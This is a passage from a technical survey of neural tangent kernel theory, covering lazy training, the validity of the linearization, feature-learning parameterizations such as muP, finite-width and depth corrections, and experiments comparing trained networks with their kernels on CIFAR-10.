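Let $f(w)$ stand for the vector of outputs on the training examples, $J$ for its matrix of first derivatives and $r$ for the errors. One small step moves the weights by $-\eta J^\top r$. The loss, $\frac12\|r\|^2$, falls by about $\eta\|J^\top r\|^2$. The matrix $J$ changes by at most $\eta\|J^\top r\|\,\|\nabla^2 f\|$, where $\|\nabla^2 f\|$ is the largest second derivative of the outputs in any direction. The relative changes in the loss and in $J$ are therefore about

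$$\frac{2\eta\,\|J^\top r\|^2}{\|r\|^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\eta\,\|J^\top r\|\,\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|J\|}.$$

Chizat and colleagues approximate $\|J^\top r\|$ by $\|J\|\,\|r\|$, which is accurate when the error consists mostly of the patterns that the network learns fastest. Dividing the second quantity by the first and dropping a factor of 2 gives

$$\kappa = \frac{\|r\|\;\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|J\|^2}.$$

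If $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1 at the start, the model can remove most of its error before its derivatives, and hence its kernel, change much. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model with a large $\kappa$ may still train lazily.

Multiplying the output by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies the second derivative by $\alpha$ and $\|J\|^2$ by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/\alpha$ as long as the distance to the target stays the same. That requires an initial output close to zero, because $\alpha$ multiplies the initial output too.

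The single-weight network $f(w) = w^2$ from the background section shows both cases. It starts at $w = 1$ with a target of 1.44. Subtracting the initial output from the network and the target, then scaling the network by $\alpha$, gives the model $\alpha(w^2 - 1)$ with a target of 0.44, and $\kappa = 0.22/\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ | Weight after training | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
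| 1 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 1.022 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.0022 | 1.0022 | 0.44% |

Without the subtraction, the model $100w^2$ starts with an output of 100 and a $\kappa$ of 0.49. For the output to reach 1.44, the weight has to fall from 1 to 0.12, which reduces the kernel by more than 98%.

Yarotsky and colleagues found a similar obstacle in larger models that learn to factorize a matrix or tensor. A suitable scaling leads to a fixed-kernel limit when the factors are independent, but there is no such limit when they are identical. The criterion may explain this, at least for matrices. Identical factors produce sums of squares on the diagonal, whose terms cannot cancel, so the initial output grows along with the derivatives and $\kappa$ stays at about one half. If the starting weights are large, training mostly shrinks the model's initial output, almost as if the target were zero.

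For smooth models whose output starts at exactly zero, Chizat and colleagues proved bounds on gradient flow over a fixed training time. They divide the loss by $\alpha^2$, because the kernel grows like $\alpha^2$ and training would otherwise speed up. The weights then move by order $1/\alpha$ and stay within order $1/\alpha^2$ of the linearized model's weights. The outputs of the two models differ by order $1/\alpha$, because the second-order Taylor term scales like $\alpha$ times the squared distance moved.

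Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger $\alpha$. The output of a two-layer ReLU network without biases is proportional to the square of the overall weight scale, so doubling every starting weight is equivalent to multiplying $\alpha$ by 4. Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network of 20 neurons on 15 points in the plane, labelled by a network of three neurons. When the starting weights were small, the neurons turned towards the directions of those three neurons, but when they were large, the network fitted the points while its neurons hardly moved.

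The effect of width follows from the same criterion. Take a two-layer network $c_n \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x)$ with random weights of mean zero. By the law of large numbers, $\|J\|^2$ grows like $n c_n^2$. No second derivative involves two different neurons, so $\|\nabla^2 f\|$ is only of order $c_n$. The initial output is of order $\sqrt{n}\,c_n$ because the random terms mostly cancel. Together,

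$$\kappa \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{n\,c_n}.$$

With the NTK factor $c_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$, both terms vanish as the network widens. With $c_n = 1/n$, the second term stays constant, and the infinite network follows the mean-field equation. Any factor that shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ leads to lazy training at large width.

Lazy training is predictable, but if the model has too few weights to fit every target, the lazy flow can end in a local minimum when a better solution exists further away. Chizat and colleagues also doubted that lazy training explains the success of practical networks, because the image networks they trained this way lost much of their accuracy.

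### How long the linearization stays accurate

The constants in the general bound grow exponentially with the training time $T$. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues obtained a gap of order $T^2/\alpha$, the same dependence on time as in the 2019 mean-field bound of Mei and colleagues. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, reduced it to order $T/\alpha$. If $R_0$ is the initial loss and the derivatives of the model change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance in weight space, the outputs of the model and its linearization differ by at most

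$$\frac{6\,\beta\,R_0\,T}{\alpha}.$$

So $\alpha$ has to grow in proportion to the training time, whereas the earlier bound required it to grow with the square of the training time. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and a tolerated gap of 0.01, the new bound covers training times up to about 100 and the old one up to about 10, ignoring constants.

The earlier proof bounds the speed of the weights by a constant over $\alpha$, so their distance from the start grows in proportion to time. The kernel drifts at the same rate, and adding up its effect over the whole run gives $T^2$. Boix-Adserà and Littwin improve both steps. First, the flow can only use up the loss that is there at the beginning, which limits its total squared speed:

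$$\int_0^T \Big\|\frac{dw}{dt}\Big\|^2 dt \le \frac{R_0}{\alpha^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|w(T) - w_0\| \le \frac{\sqrt{T R_0}}{\alpha}.$$

Second, a change in the derivatives matters only for error patterns that the model is in the middle of learning. Suppose a pattern shrinks as $e^{-s^2 t}$, where $s$ is a singular value of $J$ before scaling. Changing $s$ by a small amount $b$ changes the remaining fraction by about $2sbt\,e^{-s^2t}$. This is small when $s$ is large, because the pattern is already gone, and when $s$ is small, because training has hardly begun to reduce it. For every $s$ the change is at most $0.86\,b\sqrt{t}$. Since $b$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$, the change is at most of order $T/\alpha$. This calculation treats the altered kernel as constant, but the full proof allows it to keep changing.

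Boix-Adserà and Littwin show that no general bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. They construct a model with a single weight, $\alpha\,(w/\sqrt{T} + \beta w^2/2)$, whose gap from its linearization is as large as the upper bound allows, up to that factor. The linearization learns at the rate $1/T$, so at time $T$ it is in the middle of learning its only pattern, which is when a change in the kernel causes the largest error.

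A two-layer network in the NTK parameterization corresponds to $\alpha = \sqrt{n}$, so for a smooth, bounded nonlinearity the gap is at most of order $T/\sqrt{n}$. Lee and colleagues' theorem gives order $1/\sqrt{n}$ at all times, but its constant depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. That eigenvalue is often tiny on large datasets, and people usually stop training long before the network has learned the slowest patterns, so the $T/\sqrt{n}$ bound can be more informative. It covers only the squared loss, smooth models and gradient flow. Boix-Adserà and Littwin leave open how large steps would affect it.

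### Which infinite-width limits learn features

Each layer of a deep network has its own scale and learning speed, so a single $\alpha$ cannot describe all the ways to take the width $n$ to infinity. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified those in which every scale is a power of $n$. The weight matrix of layer $l$ is $n^{-a_l}$ times a trainable matrix, whose entries start with a standard deviation of $n^{-b_l}$. The step size is proportional to $n^{-c}$.

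The exponents determine how far training moves the activations. Suppose that the entries of the output layer's weights are of order $n^{-g}$. The gradients that reach the hidden layers then have entries of that order as well. A step changes the weight matrix of layer $l$ by $n^{-c-2a_l}$ times the product of these gradients and the incoming activations. On the next forward pass, the incoming activations are strongly correlated with those of the previous step, and their inner product adds a factor of $n$. The activations in layer $l$ therefore change by order $n^{-q_l}$, where

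$$q_l = g + c + 2a_l - 1.$$

For the first layer, $q_l$ is larger by 1, because the input has a fixed number of entries, so no factor of $n$ appears. If any $q_l$ is negative, the activations diverge. If the smallest $q_l$ is zero, each neuron's activation changes by a finite amount.

Yang and Hu proved that, apart from limits in which the outputs blow up or never change, every limit falls into one of two cases. If the smallest $q_l$ is zero, the network learns features, meaning that the inner products between its last-layer activations change. If the smallest $q_l$ is positive, training is kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel. The proof covers the hyperbolic tangent and smoothed versions of the ReLU, over a number of steps that does not grow with the width.

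The standard parameterization, which most software uses, sets $a_l = 0$ for every $l$. Its kernel grows in proportion to the width, so the step size can be at most of order $1/n$. Yang and Hu show the effect on the features in a linear network $f = V W h$, where $h$ holds the $n$ activations of the first hidden layer and $V$ the output weights. If only $W$ is trained, a step of that size changes the activations of the second hidden layer by a finite multiple of $V$, whose entries are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. A larger step, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, would change the activations by a finite amount but the output by order $\sqrt{n}$.

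Dividing the output by $\sqrt{n}$ removes the conflict, so with a fixed step size the output and the second hidden layer's activations both change by a finite amount. The first hidden layer's activations still hardly change, because the gradients that reach it have entries of order $1/n$. Multiplying that layer's effective step size by $n$ makes its activations change by a finite amount too. Yang and Hu call the result the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Its exponents are $c = 0$, $b_l = \frac12$ for every layer, and $a_l = -\frac12$ for the first layer, 0 for the middle layers and $\frac12$ for the output layer. It is the only stable choice, up to equivalent ways of writing it, in which training every layer affects the output at infinite width and the initial output weights also pass changes in the features on to the output. With one hidden layer it is the mean-field limit.

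The table gives orders of magnitude for a network with two hidden layers after a fixed number of steps. Weight changes are relative to the weights' initial size.

| | Standard | NTK | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | $1/n$ | fixed | fixed |
| Output before training | finite | finite | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Change in a first-layer weight | $n^{-3/2}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | finite |
| Change in a weight between hidden layers | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
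| Change in an output weight | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | finite |
| Change in a last-layer activation | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | finite |
| Kernel at infinite width | fixed | fixed | changes |

Even in μP, a single weight between two hidden layers changes by a fraction of its starting size that shrinks to zero as the width $n$ grows. The activations still change by a finite amount because the updates to a neuron's $n$ incoming weights line up with its input, while the random starting weights mostly cancel.

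The classification matters for pretraining, in which a network learns from one task and then adapts to another. In a kernel limit, pretraining leaves the features the same as those of a random network, so Yang and Hu conclude that it does not help there. They trained word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, and the NTK version placed US cities and states essentially at random. Networks in μP separated the two groups more clearly as the width increased.

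Most practical training uses adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient according to its recent size. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy between the kernel regime and feature learning to these optimizers. The kernel regime becomes an "operator regime", where the updates depend nonlinearly on the errors and pretraining is still useless.

Unlike the mean-field papers of 2018, Yang and Hu take the width to infinity and leave the steps discrete. They argue that practitioners usually choose the largest step size that works, which makes continuous time an unnatural approximation. For linear neurons, their limit reduces to a short recursion. Take the example from the mean-field section, with one training input of 1, a target of 1 and standard normal starting weights. A step multiplies $a + v$ by $1 - \eta r$ for every neuron and $a - v$ by $1 + \eta r$.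 If $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the accumulated factors, then

$$f = \tfrac12\,(g_+^2 - g_-^2), \qquad \Theta = g_+^2 + g_-^2.$$

With $\eta = 0.25$, the output after one, two and three steps of gradient descent is 0.5, 0.773 and 0.912. When the output reaches 1, the kernel has grown from 2 to 2.72, compared with 2.83 under gradient flow. Gradient flow keeps the product $g_+ g_-$ at 1, but each gradient descent step multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$. The two methods therefore end with different kernels, unlike in the kernel regime, and the gap remains at infinite width.

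### Corrections at finite width

A real network in the NTK parameterization has a kernel that moves a little. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, described this movement with an infinite chain of equations. The kernel's rate of change depends on a similar function of three inputs, whose own rate of change depends on a function of four, and so on:

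$$\frac{d\Theta(x,x')}{dt} = -\sum_j \Theta_3(x,x',x_j)\,r_j, \qquad \frac{d\Theta_3(x,x',x'')}{dt} = -\sum_j \Theta_4(x,x',x'',x_j)\,r_j, \quad \dots$$

Each function is the inner product of the previous function's gradient with the gradient of the output. The chain contains the prediction errors, so it describes how the kernel adapts to the labels.

In a two-layer network, $\Theta_3$ is a sum of $n$ terms of order $n^{-3/2}$, one for each neuron. Each term contains an odd power of an output weight, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is of order $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The function $\Theta_4$ is also of order $1/n$, and the next two are of order $1/n^2$. For deep networks with smooth nonlinearities, Huang and Yau proved that the kernel changes at a rate of at most order $(1+t)/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Lee and colleagues had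 proved only that the drift is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, but their measurements suggested $1/n$.

The linear network from the section on discrete steps has an especially simple chain:

$$\Theta_3 = \frac{4f}{n}, \qquad \Theta_4 = \frac{4\Theta}{n}, \qquad \Theta_5 = \frac{16 f}{n^2}.$$

Solving it shows that fitting a target of 1 from a starting output of 0 raises the kernel from 2 to $2\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, which is about 2.01 at width 100.

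One can cut off the chain by holding one of its functions constant. Keeping $\Theta$ fixed gives kernel regression with the network's initial kernel, and Huang and Yau bound the resulting error at a fixed time by order $1/n$. Keeping $\Theta_4$ fixed instead improves the bound to order $1/n^2$. Both bounds grow with a power of the training time, so they stay small for longer in wider networks. Huang and Yau also showed that gradient flow reaches zero training loss when the width is of order $m^3$, where an earlier proof for deep networks required $m^4$. A truncated chain with a moving kernel is not an infinite-width limit in Yang and Hu's sense, because the kernel's movement at any fixed time vanishes as $n$ grows.

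The starting kernel of a finite network also differs from the infinite-width one. It varies between random starts by order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and its average is off by order $1/n$. The error in the average takes long calculations to find for deep networks. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) simplifies them with a tool from particle physics. Each diagram stands for one term in an expansion, and its lines and vertices determine the term's formula and its power of $1/n$. For networks that used the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the corrected kernel agreed with averages over 100,000 random networks from a width of about 20.

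Guillen and colleagues proved that, for the ReLU, the average of $\Theta(x,x)$, the kernel of an input with itself, equals its infinite-width value at every width. The value still varies between individual networks, and the kernel between two different inputs needs finite-width corrections. In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, Kim (2026) showed that when the hidden layers are frozen, the kernel's variation between networks is enough to shift the average prediction error by order $1/n$, because predictions depend nonlinearly on the kernel.

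### Depth against width

These corrections treat the depth as fixed. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let it grow and found that in fully connected ReLU networks the fluctuations depend on the ratio of depth to width. Suppose that all hidden layers have width $n$ and that the starting weights have variance $2/n$, which keeps the average signal constant from layer to layer. Each layer then multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. Over $L$ layers the variations compound, and the average squared factor grows to about $(1 + 5/n)^L \approx e^{5L/n}$. Up to constant factors, Hanin and Nica prove the same growth for the kernel:

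$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]^2} \approx e^{5L/n}.$$

If depth $L$ and width $n$ go to infinity together, the kernel remains random and also moves during training. With an input of $d$ numbers, the first step on a single example changes $\Theta(x,x)$ by an average relative amount of order $\frac{L^2}{nd}\,e^{5L/n}$ per unit of step size. At fixed depth this falls like $1/n$, the rate that Huang and Yau found.

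Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, computed the exact limit of the ratio for the standard parameterization. When the input dimension is much smaller than the width, their formula gives the following spread for networks with 100 layers.

| Width | Depth divided by width | Standard deviation of $\Theta(x,x)$, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
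| 10,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 100 | 1 | 740% |

The variance of the starting weights also matters. For ReLU networks without biases, the edge of chaos is at a variance of $2/n$. With a larger variance, gradients grow with depth and the kernel fluctuates as much as in the table. With a smaller variance, the kernel's relative fluctuations and its expected change in the first step both vanish as depth and width grow together. Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that the kernel of a network about as deep as it is wide can stay constant only with the smaller variance. But the kernel then shrinks exponentially with depth. At a variance of $1.8/n$, it is about 34,000 times smaller after 100 layers than at the edge of chaos, so training is extremely slow unless one raises the step size to match.

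The same ratio controls how far a trained network's predictions differ from those of the infinite-width kernel, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). Hanin and Nica conjecture that a network with a small but nonzero $L/n$ would be stable enough to train, while its kernel would still move enough to learn from the data. At larger ratios, gradients vary so much between layers and random starts that training becomes numerically unstable.

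Residual networks avoid much of this problem if each block's correction is small enough. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues) extended the classification of infinite-width limits to depth. For blocks with a single layer, it found one optimal scaling, depth-μP, which multiplies each correction by $1/\sqrt{L}$. Each block then changes the squared length of the signal by a random amount with relative variance of order $1/(Ln)$, so over $L$ blocks the variance adds up to order $1/n$ instead of $L/n$.

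The order of operations inside a block also matters. Yao and colleagues showed that the signal can diverge with depth if the ReLU comes after the weight matrix in each block, because the corrections are then never negative and accumulate instead of cancelling. They trained networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 with the ReLU first. Under μP without the depth factor, the networks eventually overfitted, for example at 16 blocks. Under depth-μP, training and test loss both improved as the networks got deeper.

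## Tests on finite networks, trained from scratch and fine-tuned (2019 to 2026)

The theory gives the size of each correction as a power of the width, usually without the constant in front, so it doesn't determine whether a network with a few thousand neurons per layer trains like a kernel method. To test this, some experimenters train a network alongside its linearization and measure how far the two drift apart. Others compare the accuracy of trained networks with that of kernel regression on the same data. Both comparisons matter because a network could follow its linearization closely and still classify badly.

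### Agreement at small step sizes

Lee and colleagues also ran several experiments in the 2019 paper that contains the theorem with the step-size threshold. They used step sizes small enough for gradient flow to approximate gradient descent well, so any remaining gap between theory and experiment was almost entirely linearization error.

In one experiment, researchers trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes. They used full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 in the NTK parameterization. The closed formula for the linearized network predicted the outputs on individual images and even the paths of individual weights. It was more accurate with the network's own starting kernel than with the infinite-width kernel. That fits the sizes of the two errors, since at this width the kernel changes far less during training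 than the random starting kernel differs from its infinite-width limit. When they repeated the experiment in the ordinary parameterization, they used a step size of 0.005 divided by the width, or about 0.0000024.

They also trained 100 tanh networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples, each from a different random start. The average and spread of the outputs followed the infinite-width formulas throughout training. After training, the distribution of outputs differed noticeably from the Bayesian posterior, as the theory predicts.

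In the most realistic test, Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a type of image classifier popular at the time, and its linearization on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The network is convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. The number of filters, or channels, in a layer plays the role of the width, and every layer of this network had 1,024. Training used the squared loss, momentum, a step size of 1.0 and batches of eight images. The loss and accuracy curves of the two models agreed closely.

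The network and its linearization agreed less reliably with cross-entropy than with squared loss. Squared loss pulls each output towards a fixed target, but cross-entropy keeps pushing some outputs up indefinitely. If the network and its linearization have already separated when this steady growth begins, the gap becomes much larger. Wider networks separated from their linearizations later.

In further runs, they varied width, depth and the number of training examples. The final gap shrank as the networks got wider and grew as the dataset went from 32 to 4,096 images. Agreement on a few hundred images is therefore weak evidence about larger datasets, although the residual network result shows that agreement is possible on 50,000 images with enough channels. None of these runs used the step sizes practitioners would pick for the best accuracy.

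### An exact kernel for convolutional networks

To compare accuracies, one needs the limiting kernel itself. For convolutional networks this was long out of reach. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first practical algorithm. The kernel of two images $x$ and $x'$ now carries two extra indices, a position $p$ in the first image and a position $p'$ in the second. For ReLU networks with 3-by-3 filters, the recursion is

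$$\Theta^{(l+1)}_{p,p'} = \frac{2}{9}\sum_{a}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\sigma(u')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(u')\big]\;\Theta^{(l)}_{p+a,\,p'+a}\Big).$$

The sum runs over the nine offsets $a$ that a filter covers, and $u$ and $u'$ are the Gaussian inputs of a neuron at positions $p+a$ and $p'+a$. Apart from the averaging over offsets, this is the recursion for fully connected networks.

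The last layer determines which pairs of positions the kernel includes. A plain network gives each position in the final layer its own weight to the output, and its kernel adds up only the terms with $p = p'$. Many image networks instead average each channel over the whole image first, which is called global average pooling. Their kernel averages over all pairs of positions, so an object in one corner can match a similar object in the opposite corner. Pooling also makes the kernel take far more computation, because the recursion has to track every pair of positions for every pair of images. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 positions and so about a million pairs. Researchers had considered the exact calculation infeasible for a dataset of this size and used random sampling instead.

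Arora and colleagues compared these kernels with networks of 1,024 channels on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with the squared loss and plain stochastic gradient descent, without data augmentation, batch normalization or weight decay. Depth includes all layers, and the numbers are test accuracies in percent.

| Depth | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
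| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43%, about ten points above any earlier method with a fixed kernel and about six points below the best network. Without pooling, the network gained almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while its kernel peaked at 6 layers and then declined.

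Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits the kernel does not capture, but their experiment does not isolate width. For each network, they tried step sizes of 0.1, 1 and 10 and reported the one that performed best, without ensuring that the linearization holds at that step size. The gap between the networks and the kernel may therefore come partly from the step size.

With only 2,000 training images, the depth-11 kernel with pooling had an error of 48.1%, compared with 22.6% on the full training set. If the error falls as a power of the number of examples, these two points give an exponent of about 0.235, so halving the error would take roughly 19 times as much data. Without pooling, the exponent is about 0.16, so the error falls more slowly.

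They also computed kernels from the gradients of finite random networks with 128 channels and used them to tell airplanes from cars. These kernels were as much as five percentage points less accurate than the exact kernel, which complicates the agreement that Lee and colleagues found. A finite network's starting kernel is thus the better guide to how that network will train, but it can be worse for classifying images.

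### Pushing practical networks into the kernel regime

Chizat and colleagues took VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, subtracted its initial output and multiplied the result by $\alpha$, as in the single-weight example of the previous section. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with momentum and data augmentation for 70 epochs (passes through the training set). As $\alpha$ rose from 1 to $10^7$, the accuracy dropped substantially and then levelled off.

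To give the linearized models a better chance, they widened VGG-11 by a factor of 8 and a residual network by a factor of 7, and tuned the step size separately for ordinary and linearized training. At $\alpha = 10^7$, essentially every ReLU neuron was active on the same inputs before and after training, which strongly suggests that the networks stayed linear in their weights.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
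|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearized networks were also worse than older methods with no learned features at all, which reach 82% to 84% on the same dataset.

These gaps of 28 and 34 points overstate the weakness of the kernel. An overparameterized linear model should be able to fit its training set, but these models fitted little more than half of it. Chizat and colleagues traced this to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel's eigenvalues span such a wide range that the slowest patterns take an extremely long time to learn. Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the kernel equations directly, which gives the result of infinitely long training.

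In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues met the same obstacle when they trained a linearized convolutional network with pooling. After more than 10 million steps, it still classified fewer than 90% of the training images and about 70% of the test images correctly. Pooling worsens the kernel's conditioning by a factor equal to the number of positions, which is 1,024 here, so a pattern that would otherwise take 10,000 steps to learn takes about 10 million. The linearized model performed worse than both the original network and the exact infinite-width kernel.

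### Separating the causes of the gap

Lee and colleagues designed their 2020 study to separate effects that earlier comparisons had mixed. They started from networks trained with a small constant step size, the squared loss and no regularization, the conditions under which the theory should apply, and then changed one thing at a time. They used fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, with or without pooling. The main dataset was again CIFAR-10.

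Under the baseline conditions, the infinite-width kernels beat the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks without pooling, but lost to the convolutional networks with pooling. Larger steps, weight decay and early stopping did not make the fully connected networks as good as their kernel. Averaging the predictions of many networks trained from different starting weights did, so their deficit came mostly from random variation due to those weights. The average prediction of kernel regression has no such variation. With the same averaging, convolutional networks with pooling did much better than the best kernels.

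Larger step sizes raised the accuracy of fully connected networks and of networks with pooling by one to two points. For convolutional networks without pooling, the effect was about five points in the standard parameterization and almost nothing in the NTK parameterization. Some change is expected in theory, because steps above the threshold can alter the kernel even in a very wide network.

Weight decay breaks the correspondence for a simpler reason. With a decay strength $\mu$, each update becomes

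$$w_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\mu)\,w_k - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k),$$

so it steadily erases the random starting weights that define the kernel. If $\eta\mu = 10^{-4}$, the factor in front has shrunk any starting weight to 37% of its size after 10,000 steps. The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network without biases scales with the square of the weights, so the same decay leaves about 14% of it. Width offers no protection against this. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, the usual way to regularize kernel regression, corresponds to a different penalty, on the distance from the starting weights.

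Weight decay alone improved every architecture by one to two points. Combining it with early stopping added another 10 to 15 points for convolutional networks without pooling, which then overtook their kernels. The recursion above suggests why these networks had so much to gain. Without pooling, the kernel never compares different positions, so it cannot benefit from a convolution treating every position alike. Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting and cropping the test images. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow one trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

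The kernels improved too. The best results came from whitening the images, which removes correlations between pixels, and averaging the predictions of many kernels fitted to randomly shifted and flipped copies of the training images. The covariance kernel in the table is the function $\Sigma$ from the section on the 2018 theorem, and using it amounts to training only the output weights.

| Architecture | Tangent kernel | Covariance kernel |
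|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 83.7% | 84.8% |

The covariance kernel describes a network whose hidden layers are never trained, yet it usually outperformed the tangent kernel on three image datasets. This casts some doubt on the idea that the tangent kernel captures what training the hidden layers contributes. The covariance kernel also takes about half the memory and computation.

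Rounding error can also make a kernel look much worse than it is. The eigenvalues of these kernels fall off like a power law, and for kernels with pooling, the smallest ones are lost to rounding error at about 10,000 examples in 32-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, this should not happen before about $10^{10}$ examples.

Whether more width keeps helping seems to depend on the regularization. Lee and colleagues saw accuracy rise steadily with width in most of their settings, with one exception among the convolutional networks without pooling. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) found that when sufficiently deep networks were trained with weight decay, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at around 500 hidden units and then declined. On datasets of at most 1,000 examples, 16 units or fewer worked best. Without weight decay, accuracy did not necessarily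 decline with width.

Pleiss and Cunningham studied deep Gaussian processes, in which a single unit can already represent any function, so extra width adds no capacity. These models performed best with one or two units per layer. Pleiss and Cunningham proved that the average prediction of such a model is a mixture of kernel predictors whose kernels depend on the data. As the width grows, the mixture collapses to one fixed kernel. The two suspect that wide neural networks do well because of their greater capacity, despite losing this dependence on the data.

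### How the kernel changes in ordinary training

In *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured the kernel during ordinary training of several networks on several datasets. The kernel changed rapidly and chaotically during the first two or three epochs. By the third or fourth epoch, it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. After that it changed at a slower, constant rate. The kernel taken 15% to 45% of the way through training performed as well as the fully trained network.

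This is still compatible with a modified kernel theory, in which a short phase of feature learning fixes a good kernel and the rest of training is ordinary kernel regression. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran tested something close to this theory in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). They measured the exponent with which test error falls as the training set grows, as estimated above for the convolutional kernel. In realistic settings, networks had clearly better exponents than both their infinite-width kernels and their kernels at the start of training.

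A difference in exponents matters more than a gap of a few points because its effect grows with every additional example. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as much data removes 37% of the error, and with 0.3 it removes half. Vyas and colleagues then let the kernel learn from a fixed number of examples before freezing it, but its exponent still fell short of the network's. They also found that the kernel keeps changing through most of training, which is evidence against a short learning phase followed by a stable kernel.

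In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi tested methods for faster optimization, for estimating uncertainty and for learning several tasks in sequence that should work better than their alternatives if networks are in the kernel regime. The predicted advantages did not appear in the architectures they tested. The known convergence rates suggest that a network would have to be orders of magnitude wider than it is deep to be in the kernel regime.

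By 2026, researchers mostly took the movement of the kernel for granted and studied what it moves towards. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, compared the gradient features at the start and the end of training on the same samples, for synthetic data and for benchmark regression tasks. Training compressed them, so that the gradients for different inputs came to occupy fewer directions. A standard way to count directions is the effective dimension

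$$d = \sum_j \Big(\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda}\Big)^2,$$

where the $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization. Take ten eigenvalues of 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives an effective dimension of 8.3. If training concentrates the same total into two eigenvalues of 5, it falls to 1.9.

Kharel and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error by a quantity of this kind, evaluated at the trained weights, with a correction for the network's curvature. In their experiments, the bound agreed with the gaps they observed. The kernel is still useful here, but it has to be measured after training, so it cannot be used to predict what the network will learn.

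Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, propose a reason why the kernel moves in a preferred direction. In their theory, the noise of stochastic gradient descent favours kernels that learn fastest along the directions in function space that many different weight settings can produce. For ReLU networks these are the smooth directions. The effect grows with the noise and vanishes without it, so it does not occur under gradient flow. The argument is theoretical and assumes a simple form of noise that differs from that of ordinary small batches.

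### Are weak optimizers to blame?

Kernel theory usually describes gradient descent, but practitioners train most large models with Adam, an adaptive optimizer with momentum. In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) argued that this mismatch explains part of the kernel's poor performance and that the lack of feature learning matters less than people think.

The theoretical half of the argument concerns what a frozen network can represent. Suppose that the neurons have a density $\rho(\theta)$ over their possible weights and output weights $a(\theta)$. Training the hidden weights for a short time $\varepsilon$ moves the neurons with some velocity $V(\theta)$ and so changes the density. The network's output would change in exactly the same way if the neurons stayed put and the output weights became

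$$a(\theta)\,\big[1 - \varepsilon\,(\nabla\cdot V + V\cdot\nabla\log\rho)\big].$$

In an infinite network whose neurons cover every possible weight, the output layer can reproduce the effect of any movement of the features by strengthening some neurons and weakening others.

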